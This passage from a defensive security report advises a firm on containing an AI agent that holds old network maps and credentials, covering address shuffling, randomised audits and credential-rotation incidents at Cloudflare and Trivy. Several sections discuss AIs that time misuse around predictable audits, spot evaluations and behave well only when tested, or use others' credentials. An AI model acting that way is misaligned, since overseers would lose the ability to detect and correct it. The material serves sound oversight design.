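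Fast changes reduced the success rate of attacks to between 4% and 20%, depending on the type, and the attacks took between 160 and 311 seconds. The changes didn't interrupt service, and they let the network carry up to 31% more traffic.

These attackers knew the network changed, but not its internal layout or the timetable. Penrow's agent spent three weeks working on the network with a map of it, so these figures are probably too optimistic for Penrow. The long chain of steps also gave the defence more chances to interrupt the attack than it would have at Penrow.

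### The cost to everyone else

Few organisations use moving target defences other than memory-layout randomisation. *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, a 2016 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suggests this is because most of the others disrupt legitimate users and administrators as well as attackers. It recommends looking for things that attackers depend on and other people don't. Exact memory positions are an example, since ordinary users never need to know them, and the paper estimates that randomising them imposes an overhead of less than 1% on users.

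Network addresses are disruptive to change because every program that connects to a machine depends on its address. Clark, Sun and Poovendran, in *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, assume that changing the address breaks every outside connection to the machine. To time the change, they weigh the chance that an attacker has found the machine against the number of connections that would break, so it makes sense to wait until few connections are open unless that chance is high.

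A translating device can keep connections open when addresses change, but designers have to plan for it. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) describes a system that shuffles the addresses of electric car chargers. The chargers stay connected to their operator for long periods, so their connections have to survive every shuffle. Li (2026), in *LLM*, lists other drawbacks of address shuffling: it adapts poorly to different network layouts, uses resources even when nobody is attacking, and needs large blocks of unused addresses.

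Cho and colleagues describe a survey of 120 security experts that compared the costs and benefits of 39 moving target techniques. Randomising memory layouts or a program's instruction codes ranked best, and randomising networks ranked worst. The survey measured benefits only by how much work the techniques made for attackers, but its ranking is consistent with what Connell's team found.

### Faster attackers and attackers inside

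AI makes timeliness harder to achieve. If the intervals between changes are memoryless and average μ seconds, the chance that an attack lasting *a* seconds finishes before the next change is e^(−a/μ). A 28-second attack has a 39% chance when changes come every 30 seconds on average. If AI made the attack ten times faster, the chance would be 91%. To bring it back to 39%, the server would have to change its address every three seconds on average, which is impossible if each change takes 9.6 seconds.

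A tenfold increase may be too much to expect in that experiment, where the attacker was already a script. AI probably saves more time when an attacker has to interpret what it finds and decide what to do next, which used to take a person hours or days. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacking agent based on a language model completed one practice network in 77 minutes without a script. If an agent can map Penrow's network in an hour instead of two days, it will have a correct map 96% of the time even if every address changes daily.

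Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested defences against this kind of attacker, though they didn't test address shuffling. They put defending AI agents on the same networks to strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond. The attacker captured every target on a network of six machines and another of 30 when there was no defender, and none on either network against the best defence.

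On a simulated business network, a defender based on a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than a larger model had, but it didn't replace the credentials and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. A firm that changes its network but leaves the old credentials working could have the same problem.

In one of the arrangements tested, a single defending agent had full control of every machine. Penrow would have to be careful with this, because it would expose the entire network to another AI and create a much longer exposure register than the first agent did.

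*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, also describes a defense against AI attackers that uses deception instead of shuffling, including false leads and planted secrets that reveal an AI intruder. The Sandia paper describes an earlier mathematical comparison in which decoy machines worked better than address shuffling, and the two together worked best. But an agent with Penrow's map already knows which addresses are real, so adding decoys without moving the real machines wouldn't fool it.

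An AI that stays inside the network is a more basic problem than a fast one. Moving target defences let authorised users find the new setting while hiding it from everyone else, but a working agent is an authorised user and can request an address from the lookup service like any other program. Green's team acknowledge that a lookup service can't distinguish a legitimate client from an automated attacker that requests an address and uses it immediately. The only remedy is to limit what the agent is permitted to look up.

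### Penrow's map of 200 machines

Suppose Penrow's map records the kinds of information in the table. New addresses would make only some of it out of date.

| What the map records | Do new addresses make it out of date? | More useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine addresses | Yes, until someone looks them up | Use a large range and restrict lookups |
| Machine names | No | Give the most important machines random names |
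| Which machines accept connections from which | Mostly not | Allow fewer connections |
| Software on each machine | No | Update it or replace it |
| What each machine does | No | None that is practical |

Penrow should start by moving its backup server, because this adds a second barrier in case staff miss one of the backup tokens. It should wait until the agent's access has ended, then give the server a random name and address that don't appear on the wiki or in the general directory.

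An intruder will find the new address after about 128 guesses if it is in the old block of 256, but nobody will find it by guessing in a range of 2⁶⁴ addresses. Moving the server again every week would at most double the number of guesses needed, so a single move provides nearly all the benefit until somebody learns the new address. Penrow could also leave a decoy at the old address. No legitimate program should still be using that address, so the decoy would expose anyone who follows the old map.

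Staff should also set the server to accept connections only from the machine that writes the backups. This protects the server even from an AI that knows the new address, as long as the AI can't control that machine. If the deployment system can install software on the machine, Penrow has to limit who can request those installations, because otherwise an AI could use them to take control of it.

If Penrow keeps using the agent to run the deployment system, Penrow can let the agent refer to machines by labels such as "depot group 3" and have the deployment system look up the addresses. The agent can then do its job without being able to map the network again, but Penrow still has to restrict what the agent can install and where.

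It probably isn't worth moving the other machines just to make the map out of date. At 9.6 seconds each, moving all 200 would cause only 32 minutes of downtime, but staff would also have to find every program that contains an old address. Penrow could instead assign a new address whenever it replaces or upgrades a machine, since staff have to check the machine's connections then anyway.

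## Making monitoring and audits unpredictable

Moving a fixed audit date helps only until the next AI agent reads the new date in the calendar. Penrow therefore needs to choose its audit dates at random and keep them secret.

The best evidence on whether unpredictability matters comes from regulators' inspections of polluters, restaurants and nursing homes. None of it involves AI, but it shows how much behaviour can depend on the inspection timetable, even among people who aren't trying to do harm.

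### A public calendar for air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed them face expensive restrictions. Measuring the particles takes a lot of manual work, so many sites measure them only one day in six. The EPA publishes the dates for the whole following year.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. The satellite detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

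The calendar almost certainly caused the gap. There was no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the one-in-six-day sites shut down, the gap around them disappeared. Pollution rose on the days they would have taken measurements and hardly changed on other days, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back only on monitored days.

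The gap was also much larger when a county was at risk of exceeding the permitted annual average for particles. It was over 7% if the county's level in the previous month had been above that average, and there was no gap if the level had been far below it. Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts, because they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy.

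If Penrow watched an AI on a known schedule, it could easily miss a similar pattern. A difference of 1.6% looks harmless, and the behaviour behind it may appear only when there is a lot to gain. Zou could detect the difference only because the satellite kept measuring when the ground monitors were off. Penrow could likewise review a few random sessions outside the schedule and compare them with the scheduled ones. If the scheduled sessions look better, the AI may be responding to the schedule.

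More frequent monitoring seems to help a lot. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of a response at those far from any daily monitor. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 per site per year, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six, so the EPA could have had six times as many measurements for about twice the money. Penrow should check whether its own costs are similar before settling for a sample.

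### Inspections by appointment

Health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, normally visit kitchens without warning. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, they began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, which required an appointment. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024; journal version 2025) compared 619 of these kitchens with 13,660 establishments that still received surprise visits.

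An inspector may see less on a video call, so Makofske began with five kinds of violation that staff had to test for on camera with a thermometer or chemical test strips. Video inspections found 53% fewer of these than earlier surprise visits had, after allowing for changes at the other establishments. When surprise visits resumed, the number returned to its old level. Nearly all of the drop appeared at each kitchen's first video inspection, so staff probably used the advance notice to fix problems rather than learning better habits from the calls.

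The notice also seems to have made hygiene worse between inspections. The first surprise visits after the video period found 25% more violations of all kinds than visits before it (28% in Makofske's 2025 revision). The county hadn't announced that surprise visits would resume, so the kitchens were still acting as if they would get notice. By the second surprise visit, violations weighted by severity were close to their old level.

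Even very short notice can make an inspection less effective. Inspectors in Las Vegas often check several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall during one visit, which gives the later ones a little warning. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, found that a restaurant received 21% more demerits, and 31% more citations for critical violations, when it was inspected first than when the inspector started elsewhere in the building.

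AI agents that share notes are much like those restaurants, because a review of one agent may warn the rest. Makofske suggests sending a team so that several inspections can start at once. Penrow can get the same effect by saving every agent's logs before reviewing any of them.

A cook who hears that an inspector is in the building can still throw out the spoiled food, but an agent that learns of a review after a session can't remove the evidence, provided that Penrow keeps the logs where the agent can't change them. Penrow therefore mainly has to keep an agent from knowing, while it works, whether anyone will review that session.

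### Why the rule can be public

In his Maricopa study, Makofske describes the usual theory of why inspections deter people. Breaking a rule carries an expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by how likely the rule-breaker thinks detection is. A simple inspection game shows how this could apply to an AI.

Suppose an AI gains *G* from a misuse that nobody notices and loses *F* if Penrow catches it, perhaps because Penrow ends its access. If *s* is the chance that Penrow catches the misuse, the AI's expected gain is

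(1 − s)G − sF

This is negative if *s* is greater than G/(G + F), so the AI then does better by leaving the token alone. Penrow's reviewers won't notice every misuse in the sessions they review. If they catch 80%, Penrow has to review a larger share of sessions than *s*, as in the table.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Chance of detection needed to deter | Share of sessions Penrow has to review |
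|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 62.5% |
| 4 times as large | 20% | 25% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 12.5% |
| 19 times as large | 5% | 6.25% |

None of these figures depends on keeping the review rate secret. Suppose the loss is nine times the gain and Penrow reviews 15% of sessions at random. An AI that knows the rate can work out that its expected loss from misuse exceeds its expected gain, but one that doesn't know it might guess 5% and take the risk, as the kitchens in Maricopa seem to have done when surprise visits returned. Penrow should therefore tell the agent the rate if it is high enough to deter misuse. Publishing a rate that is too low would reveal that it is too low.

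Penrow also has to keep to its review rate when nothing seems to be happening, just as it does with its timetable for replacing tokens. If it decides each evening whether a review seems worthwhile, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, with just enough misuse to justify a review.

If a review costs $40, catches 80% of misuse and prevents a $100,000 loss each time it catches some, it breaks even at a misuse rate of 40/(0.8 × 100,000), or one session in 2,000. A firm can do better by committing to review a large enough share of sessions that a rational AI has no reason to misuse anything.

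As with token replacement, Penrow can't rely on these thresholds for an AI. A random draw is still useful because it can catch an AI it doesn't deter.

### The odds of catching harm

Suppose Penrow reviews 10% of sessions, picked at random, and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful sessions they read. Penrow then has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance of catching a given harmful session and a 92% chance of missing it. If there are five harmful sessions, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92⁵, or about 66%, so Penrow has about a 34% chance of catching at least one.

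This figure is the same whether or not the AI knows that Penrow reviews 10%. But if the AI knows which 10% was drawn, it can confine the harm to the 90% that Penrow won't review, and the chance of catching it falls to zero.

| Share of sessions reviewed | 1 harmful session | 5 harmful sessions | 20 harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 34% | 81% |
| 25% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
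| 100% | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last two columns are somewhat optimistic, because they assume that a reviewer who misses one harmful session is no more likely to miss the next. Suppose instead that reviewers always recognise 80% of the kinds of harm and never recognise the other 20%. With 10% of sessions reviewed, the chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful sessions of the same kind is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 70%. Even if Penrow reviewed every session, the chance would be only 80%.

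Reviewing sessions at random also lets Penrow estimate how much harm it is missing. If it reviews 100 of 1,000 sessions and finds two harmful ones, its best estimate is 2/0.08, or 25 in total. If it reviews 300 random sessions and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of all sessions were harmful in a way its reviewers usually catch. Penrow can't make either estimate from a known schedule, because the AI may behave differently in the sessions that the schedule leaves out.

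Police have used the same idea for patrols. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints and which terminals to search with dogs. Its designers at the University of Southern California assumed that an attacker could watch the airport for a long time and learn the odds of each choice. So the program calculated the odds that would work best against someone who already knew them, then used those odds to choose at random each time.

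Random patrols usually work best when they protect some targets more often than others. Suppose an attacker can choose between one target worth 3 and another worth 1, and a single patrol can protect either. If the patrol spends half its time at each, the attacker picks the more valuable target and expects to gain 1.5. If the patrol spends three-quarters of its time at the more valuable target, the attacker expects to gain 0.75 from either one, half as much.

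ARMOR is better evidence that random patrols are practical than that they prevent attacks. Serious attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one proves very little, and the same is true of a year without incident at Penrow.

### The quiet time after an audit

Penrow's managers may want a guarantee that every quarter includes an audit. Suppose they pick one of the quarter's 90 days at random and keep it secret. If the audit takes place on day 20, anyone who notices it knows there won't be another in the remaining 70 days. On average, about 45 audit-free days follow an audit.

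The guarantee gives away information before the audit too. On the first day, the chance of an audit is 1 in 90. If there has been no audit by the end of day 80, one must happen in the next 10 days, and if there has still been none by the end of day 89, an audit on day 90 is certain.

Inspectors don't announce their visits to US nursing homes, but Gandhi, Olenski and Shi explain that staff can easily predict them because they usually happen once a year. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (2025), they report that homes put in less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern.

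They estimate that making the timing unpredictable would increase effort as much as 10% more inspections would. This effect is much smaller than the 53% in Maricopa, probably because nursing homes already have only a rough idea of when inspectors will come, while the kitchens had appointments. Unpredictable timing is still good value, since Penrow can schedule audits with a random number generator and doesn't need to hire another auditor.

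Memoryless timing removes the safe period after an audit. Each morning, Penrow has a 1 in 90 chance of holding an audit, regardless of when it held the last one. But a quarter has a (89/90)⁹⁰, or 37%, chance of passing without an audit, and about one year in 55 has none. Managers who have promised a regulator or an insurer a quarterly audit can't accept that.

Penrow could combine the two methods by guaranteeing one audit on a random day each quarter and holding extra audits at memoryless times, averaging one a quarter. The table compares this plan with others.

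| Plan | Average audits per quarter | Quarters with no audit | Average number of days known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on a random day | 1 | None | 45 |
| Memoryless | 1 | 37% | None |
| Two on random days | 2 | None | 30 |
| Memoryless | 2 | 13% | None |
| One on a random day, plus memoryless extras | 2 | None | None |

The combination (bottom row) avoids both problems, but it is weaker than it looks against an AI that waits until it knows the guaranteed audit is over. If that AI then misuses a token for 10 days, there is an 11% chance of an extra audit in that time. The chance would be 20% if Penrow made all its audits memoryless at the same total cost. The guaranteed audit reassures managers but does nothing to discourage an AI that has already seen it happen. Penrow should therefore guarantee only as many audits as somebody requires and make the rest memoryless.

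The same leak occurs when staff work through a list. If Penrow audits 10 of its 200 machines each week and never repeats one until it has covered them all, it takes 20 weeks to finish. Halfway through, an agent that has seen the audit reports knows of 100 machines that nobody will check for at least 10 weeks. If staff pick 10 machines at random from the full list every week, any machine could be audited in any week, but they can expect to miss 36% of the machines in any 20 weeks. They could pick five at random from the machines they haven't yet covered and five at random from the full list. Every machine then gets an audit within 40 weeks and always has at least a 2.5% chance of one in the coming week.

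Penrow could also try to hide that an audit has taken place. Staff can review copies of the logs without leaving a calendar entry or a ticket for the agent to find. This makes the leak smaller, but it gives Penrow another secret to keep, and people may mention the audit in messages that the agent can read. Memoryless audits don't need this secrecy, because an agent gains nothing by knowing that one has just happened.

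### What Penrow can draw again

Penrow can randomly reselect which sessions to review, when to check them, who reviews them and which test scenarios to use.

For sessions, the safest time to make the draw is after the session has ended. No agent can read a draw that doesn't exist yet, though Penrow still has to keep the seed secret. But Penrow then learns about any harm only after it has happened. To stop harm in progress, it has to decide earlier which sessions to watch, and keep that decision out of any system the agent can read.

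The draw should favour sessions in which an agent could do more damage. Suppose Penrow has 1,000 sessions a month and can review 100. If 100 of the sessions give access to the customer database or the backups, Penrow could review 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. Its chance of catching a single harmful act would then rise from 8% to 40% in a sensitive session and fall to 4.4% in an ordinary one.

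Makofske's Maricopa study offers some support for reviewing an agent less often once it has a clean record. Kitchens with a perfect record in 2018 hardly changed their behaviour when appointments replaced surprise visits, and he proposes moving some inspections from clean, lower-risk kitchens to higher-risk ones with serious violations. But in the Las Vegas study, he warns that if firms can anticipate inspections, such a policy may end up targeting those that are worst at anticipating them. Because an AI that could predict its audits would have an excellent record, Penrow should base the odds of a review mainly on what a session gives access to, and should never let them fall to zero.

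Penrow also needs a rule for missing records. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied air monitors that were supposed to run continuously. State and local governments operate these monitors, which are typically each allowed to miss up to 25% of their scheduled data in a quarter. One monitor in Jersey City collected data 33% less often on days when the city had issued a pollution alert. The researchers examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

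There may be innocent reasons for this. EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before a period of high pollution. Either way, the EPA leaves out the missing days, which amounts to assuming they were like the others. If Penrow draws a session and finds part of its log missing, staff should investigate that session rather than just draw another. An agent also shouldn't be able to decide when logging is switched off.

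The timing of reviews matters within a session as well as between sessions, because nobody can read the full record of a job as long as the three-week rebuild of Penrow's installation system. Staff could divide the record into hours and give each hour the same chance of being reviewed. If they always read the first and last hours, the agent could learn that nobody checks the middle.

Changing reviewers helps because every reviewer has blind spots. Suppose Penrow uses a person and a monitoring program, and the program never detects one kind of harm that the person always catches. If the program does all the reviews, Penrow will never catch that harm. If Penrow reviews 10% of sessions and assigns each one to the person or the program at random, it has a 5% chance of catching each session with that harm and a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 such sessions. It would do better to have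 both review every session it picks, if the person has time.

Test scenarios are made-up situations that give an AI a chance to misbehave without doing any damage, such as a folder containing a fake password. Drawing a new random set for each round of testing works only if there are many to choose from. Suppose Penrow has 50 scenarios and draws 10 each round. After five rounds, it will have used 67% of them on average. A model with notes from those rounds, or a later model trained on the transcripts, would already have seen about seven of the next 10. With 5,000 scenarios, it would have seen about one in 100 of the next round's scenarios.

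AI can help write thousands of test scenarios, which would be very slow to do by hand. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change the tasks and surroundings in a test, observe how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. The company says this has uncovered models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, among other failures. An auditor agent learns a lot about how a firm tests its models, so Penrow would need to keep the auditor's notes away from the agents it tests and set up a separate exposure register for the auditor.

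### Tests that a model recognises

Choosing a test's date at random does not prevent a model from recognizing the test by its content. OpenAI says that models are getting better at noticing artificial details, so that a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously fake to the next.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

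*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to showing when a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during audits and looked for cases in which treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

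It isn't obvious whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI compared how models respond to warnings in tests and in real use, and found that the models most prone to reasoning about tests respected warnings more often in real use. A model may behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real, or because it misunderstands the test's purpose.

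The danger for Penrow is a model that behaves well when it suspects a test and can usually tell tests from real work. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of tests and 5% of real sessions (the second figure is invented), and misuses a credential whenever it isn't suspicious. It would misuse credentials in 4% of tests and 95% of real sessions, so the tests would understate the problem by a factor of about 24. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real sessions, the two rates would be the same. Penrow therefore doesn't need to eliminate suspicion, as long as the model can't tell tests from real work.

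Building tests from real work can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. When a task involves tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that it is a test. Penrow could build scenarios from its own old tickets, after replacing any working credentials in them with fakes.

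Tests that a model recognises can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. Chen and Dillender (2025) found a similar pattern in nursing homes. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, they conclude that inspection ratings probably don't reflect a home's absolute quality, because homes respond strategically to inspections, but that the ratings do predict which homes are better than others. Penrow could reasonably use test results to choose between two models, but shouldn't use them to estimate how often the chosen one will misuse a credential.

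Reviewing real sessions after they end gives an agent no artificial scenario to recognise. But most real sessions offer few opportunities for serious harm, so it could take years of reviews to learn how an agent behaves when one comes up. Penrow therefore needs tests for those rare situations as well as random reviews of everyday work.

### When one act is enough

Random reviews are much better at catching repeated harm than a single harmful act. In the example with 10% of sessions reviewed, Penrow has an 81% chance of catching an agent that does harm in 20 sessions, but only an 8% chance of catching one that does harm once. Reviewing every session raises the chance of catching a single harmful act to 80%, but the review may still come after the backups are gone.

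Penrow should check each of the few actions that could do lasting damage before it takes effect. Staff already approve each update to the parcel scanners under the arrangement for its next agent, and they could do the same for deleting backups or exporting the customer database. Knowing about these checks in advance doesn't help an agent, because it can't wait for a day without them. If such actions come up only a few times a week, approving them all will probably take less time than reading 100 transcripts a month.

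## Checking that the old knowledge no longer works

Suppose Penrow's staff report that they have replaced all 60 tokens, moved the backup server and drawn new audit dates. Somebody now has to judge whether an AI with the old notes could still use them. A list of finished jobs is weak evidence. Staff at Cloudflare, and at the software project Trivy, also replaced their exposed credentials, and intruders still got in with ones they had missed. Penrow can run four checks:

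1. Try every old credential and confirm that its service refuses it.
2. Compare the exposure register with the list of what staff changed.
3. Confirm that nobody with old access could have read the new values.
4. Give a tester the old notes and see whether they beat a tester without them.

Whoever replaced the tokens shouldn't also run the checks, because they will probably overlook the same things twice. The exposed agent shouldn't run the checks either, because it would find out which of its old tokens still work.

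### Trying every old credential

For the first check, Penrow has to keep a copy of each old token after replacing it. Staff should keep the copies in a locked store that no agent can open and destroy them when the checks are over. The tester logs in with each old token, notes whether the service accepts it, and does nothing else.

The tester should also try each token once before staff revoke it. A login can fail because the tester used the wrong address or a firewall blocked the request. If the same login worked an hour earlier, revocation is a much more likely explanation.

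Testing a token once after revoking it may not be enough. Jones's *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* describes a rotation in which engineers deleted an old key at 20:37, but the service that still depended on it showed no trouble until 21:38 because the deletion took time to spread through the storage system. A tester who tried the key at 20:40 might have found it accepted in some places and rejected in others. Penrow's tester should try each token on every server that accepted it, and again a day later.

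GitGuardian ran this kind of test on a large scale and found that 64% of the leaked secrets in its 2022 data still worked in January 2026. If the other 36% stopped working at a steady rate over about three and a half years, owners were disabling about 12% of the remaining secrets each year, and about half would still work after five years.

GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, so it benefits from an alarming figure. A login either works or doesn't, so the company had little room to exaggerate the result, but it did choose the sample. Many of the owners may never have known about the leak, so the figure is better evidence that people leave leaked credentials unchanged than that replacement fails when they attempt it.

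According to Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP*, whoever held the credentials stolen in a series of attacks in 2026 also quickly checked which ones still worked, then used them to explore the victims' systems. If Penrow doesn't test its old tokens, someone else may be the first to find one that still works.

### Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials

Trying the old tokens to see whether they still work only checks the tokens on the list. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gives Cloudflare's account of the damage a few omissions did in 2023. Cloudflare protects and speeds up websites for other companies.

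On 18 October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace all of them, but out of thousands it left one access token and three service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) unchanged because staff believed that nothing used them. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, Cloudflare had replaced 99.8% of them.

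| Credential left unchanged | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for the support tool Moveworks | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its wiki and bug reports |
| Account for the planning tool Smartsheet | Administrator access to the bug reports |
| Account for the code store Bitbucket | Source code |
| Account for a cloud environment | A separate system with no customer data |

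Nothing happened for 27 days, until an intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November to see what they opened. Several attempts failed, but the next day the intruder used the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account to reach the wiki and the bug reports. On 16 November, the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's. The new account would have kept working even if Cloudflare had disabled the Smartsheet account.

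The intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug reports. Some of those reports dealt with how Cloudflare replaced its secrets and responded to the Okta break-in. On 22 November, the intruder returned, installed a program to keep its access and reached the source code. Over the next day, it viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server. Nearly all of the 76 concerned backups, remote access, staff identity or how Cloudflare ran its global network.

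An automatic alert reached the security team on 23 November. Staff disabled the Smartsheet account within 35 minutes and found the fake employee account 48 minutes later. The last sign of the intruder was on the morning of 24 November.

The intruder had spent ten days reading a small, well-chosen part of Cloudflare's internal documents, and the company had to assume that this knowledge could help someone get back in. It replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder. It also wiped and reinstalled every machine in its global network.

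The intruder had tried and failed to enter a machine in a new São Paulo data centre that wasn't yet in use. Cloudflare sent the equipment back to its manufacturers. They found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

This work occupied much of Cloudflare's technical staff from 27 November to 5 January, and some of it continued afterwards. Replacing four more credentials in October would have taken far less work. Prince and colleagues report that the intruder reached no customer data and made no changes to the global network, and an outside firm, CrowdStrike, found nothing that Cloudflare's own investigation had missed.

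Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a government. An AI with the four credentials in its notes could have used them the same way, because the mistake was in Cloudflare's list.

### Comparing the lists in both directions

Penrow's tester should go through the exposure register line by line. Each token needs a record of when its service disabled it and what, if anything, replaced it. If staff left a token unchanged, the tester needs the reason and the name of the person who decided.

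Thinking that nothing uses a token is a poor reason to leave it active. Revoking an unused token breaks nothing, and if something does break, staff learn that the token was in use and needed replacing.

The tester should then work in the other direction, starting from the tokens that still work. Each service that issues tokens can usually list the ones it accepts and their creation dates. If a token dates from before the agent's access ended, staff either missed it or never entered it in the register. This check catches mistakes in the register itself, which a line-by-line comparison can't do.

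The same lists show accounts that somebody created during the task. Kudelski Security's *Investigating Two Variants of the Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* describes such a search at a firm whose cloud keys thieves had taken. The thieves could have used those keys to create new users or keys that would have kept working after the firm replaced the stolen ones. The investigators exported the complete list of users and permissions from both affected cloud accounts and found that the thieves had not added or changed anything.

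### Trivy and the tokens that replaced the stolen ones

A firm can replace every token on its list and still fail if someone reads the new tokens while an old one still works. This may have happened to Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Many firms run it automatically whenever they build software, on machines that also hold passwords and keys.

In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfigured automated job to obtain an access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The token belonged to aqua-bot, a service account that could change many of Aqua's public projects. Somebody then used it to hide Trivy's code from the public and delete years of releases, according to Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026).

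The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. Aqua Security later found that the replacement was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker still had working credentials.

Trivy's maintainers write in their GitHub security advisory, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), that they didn't revoke all the credentials at once and that the work took a few days. They say the attacker may have used a still-valid token during that time to read the new secrets as staff created them.

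In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) first wrote that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's stolen token, then corrected himself because failures in the project's scheduled jobs suggested that staff had replaced it around 28 February. So the attacker had either kept a different credential or obtained a new one. Proulx also found that Trivy was still signing some of its software packages with the same key it had used since 2019.

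In the second attack, on 19 March, the attacker used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy, which was available for about three hours. The attacker also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, so for about 12 hours firms that requested an old, trusted version received malicious code. The code searched each machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker.

Aqua removed the malicious files that evening. On 22 March, the attacker published two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. The advisory attributes the Docker Hub releases to separate stolen credentials. Aqua found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems.

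Other companies suffered much of the damage. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) gives Australian police estimates for all the attacks by TeamPCP, the group accused of the March attack: more than 1,000 organisations affected, over 500,000 credentials stolen and repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Trivy was one of several projects the group allegedly attacked, so only part of this damage resulted from the incomplete replacement.

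### Whether an AI took the first token

Many reports blamed the February theft on hackerbot-claw, an account that spent about ten days attacking public software projects. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", and Sharma treats it as AI. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* also reports that the account used an AI agent called OpenClaw to find targets. The account may well have been an AI, though the description in its profile could be false.

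It is less clear that the bot took the token first. Boost Security found that another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked Trivy about five hours before the bot's campaign began, and had probably received the token within minutes. One of Trivy's maintainers thought at the time that the same attacker was behind both accounts. But *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac.me, 2026), Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy's record of the attacks, quotes Aqua's later finding that the bot's behaviour differed from the other events Aqua had examined. McCarthy says the claim that the bot compromised Trivy is false.

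Sharma's evidence complicates this. The bot's code ran in Trivy's build system on 28 February, and 19 minutes later somebody used a stolen token to change the project. The bot could have stolen the token a second time. Nobody has shown whether the person behind MegaGame10418 used an AI.

It is also unclear whether the same attacker returned in March. Aqua Security describes a single attacker who kept access throughout. Wiz's *Trivy Compromised* calls the March attack distinct from the earlier one, and OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) says nobody has confirmed whether TeamPCP ran the bot or took over another attacker's access. Police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP in August 2026, but the charges that Help Net Security lists don't settle who took the token in February.

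The case is therefore poor evidence about how an AI behaves with stolen credentials but much better evidence about replacing them, because a slow replacement leaves the same gap no matter who holds the old token.

### Who could have read the new values

Suppose Penrow creates a new database token at 10:00 on Monday and saves it in its password store. One of the old installation tokens can open that store until staff revoke the old token at noon on Wednesday. For those 50 hours, anyone with the old token could read the new one.

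Penrow would pass the first two checks because its services reject both old tokens and both are on the list of changes. But the new database token is exposed, and it has its full useful life left.

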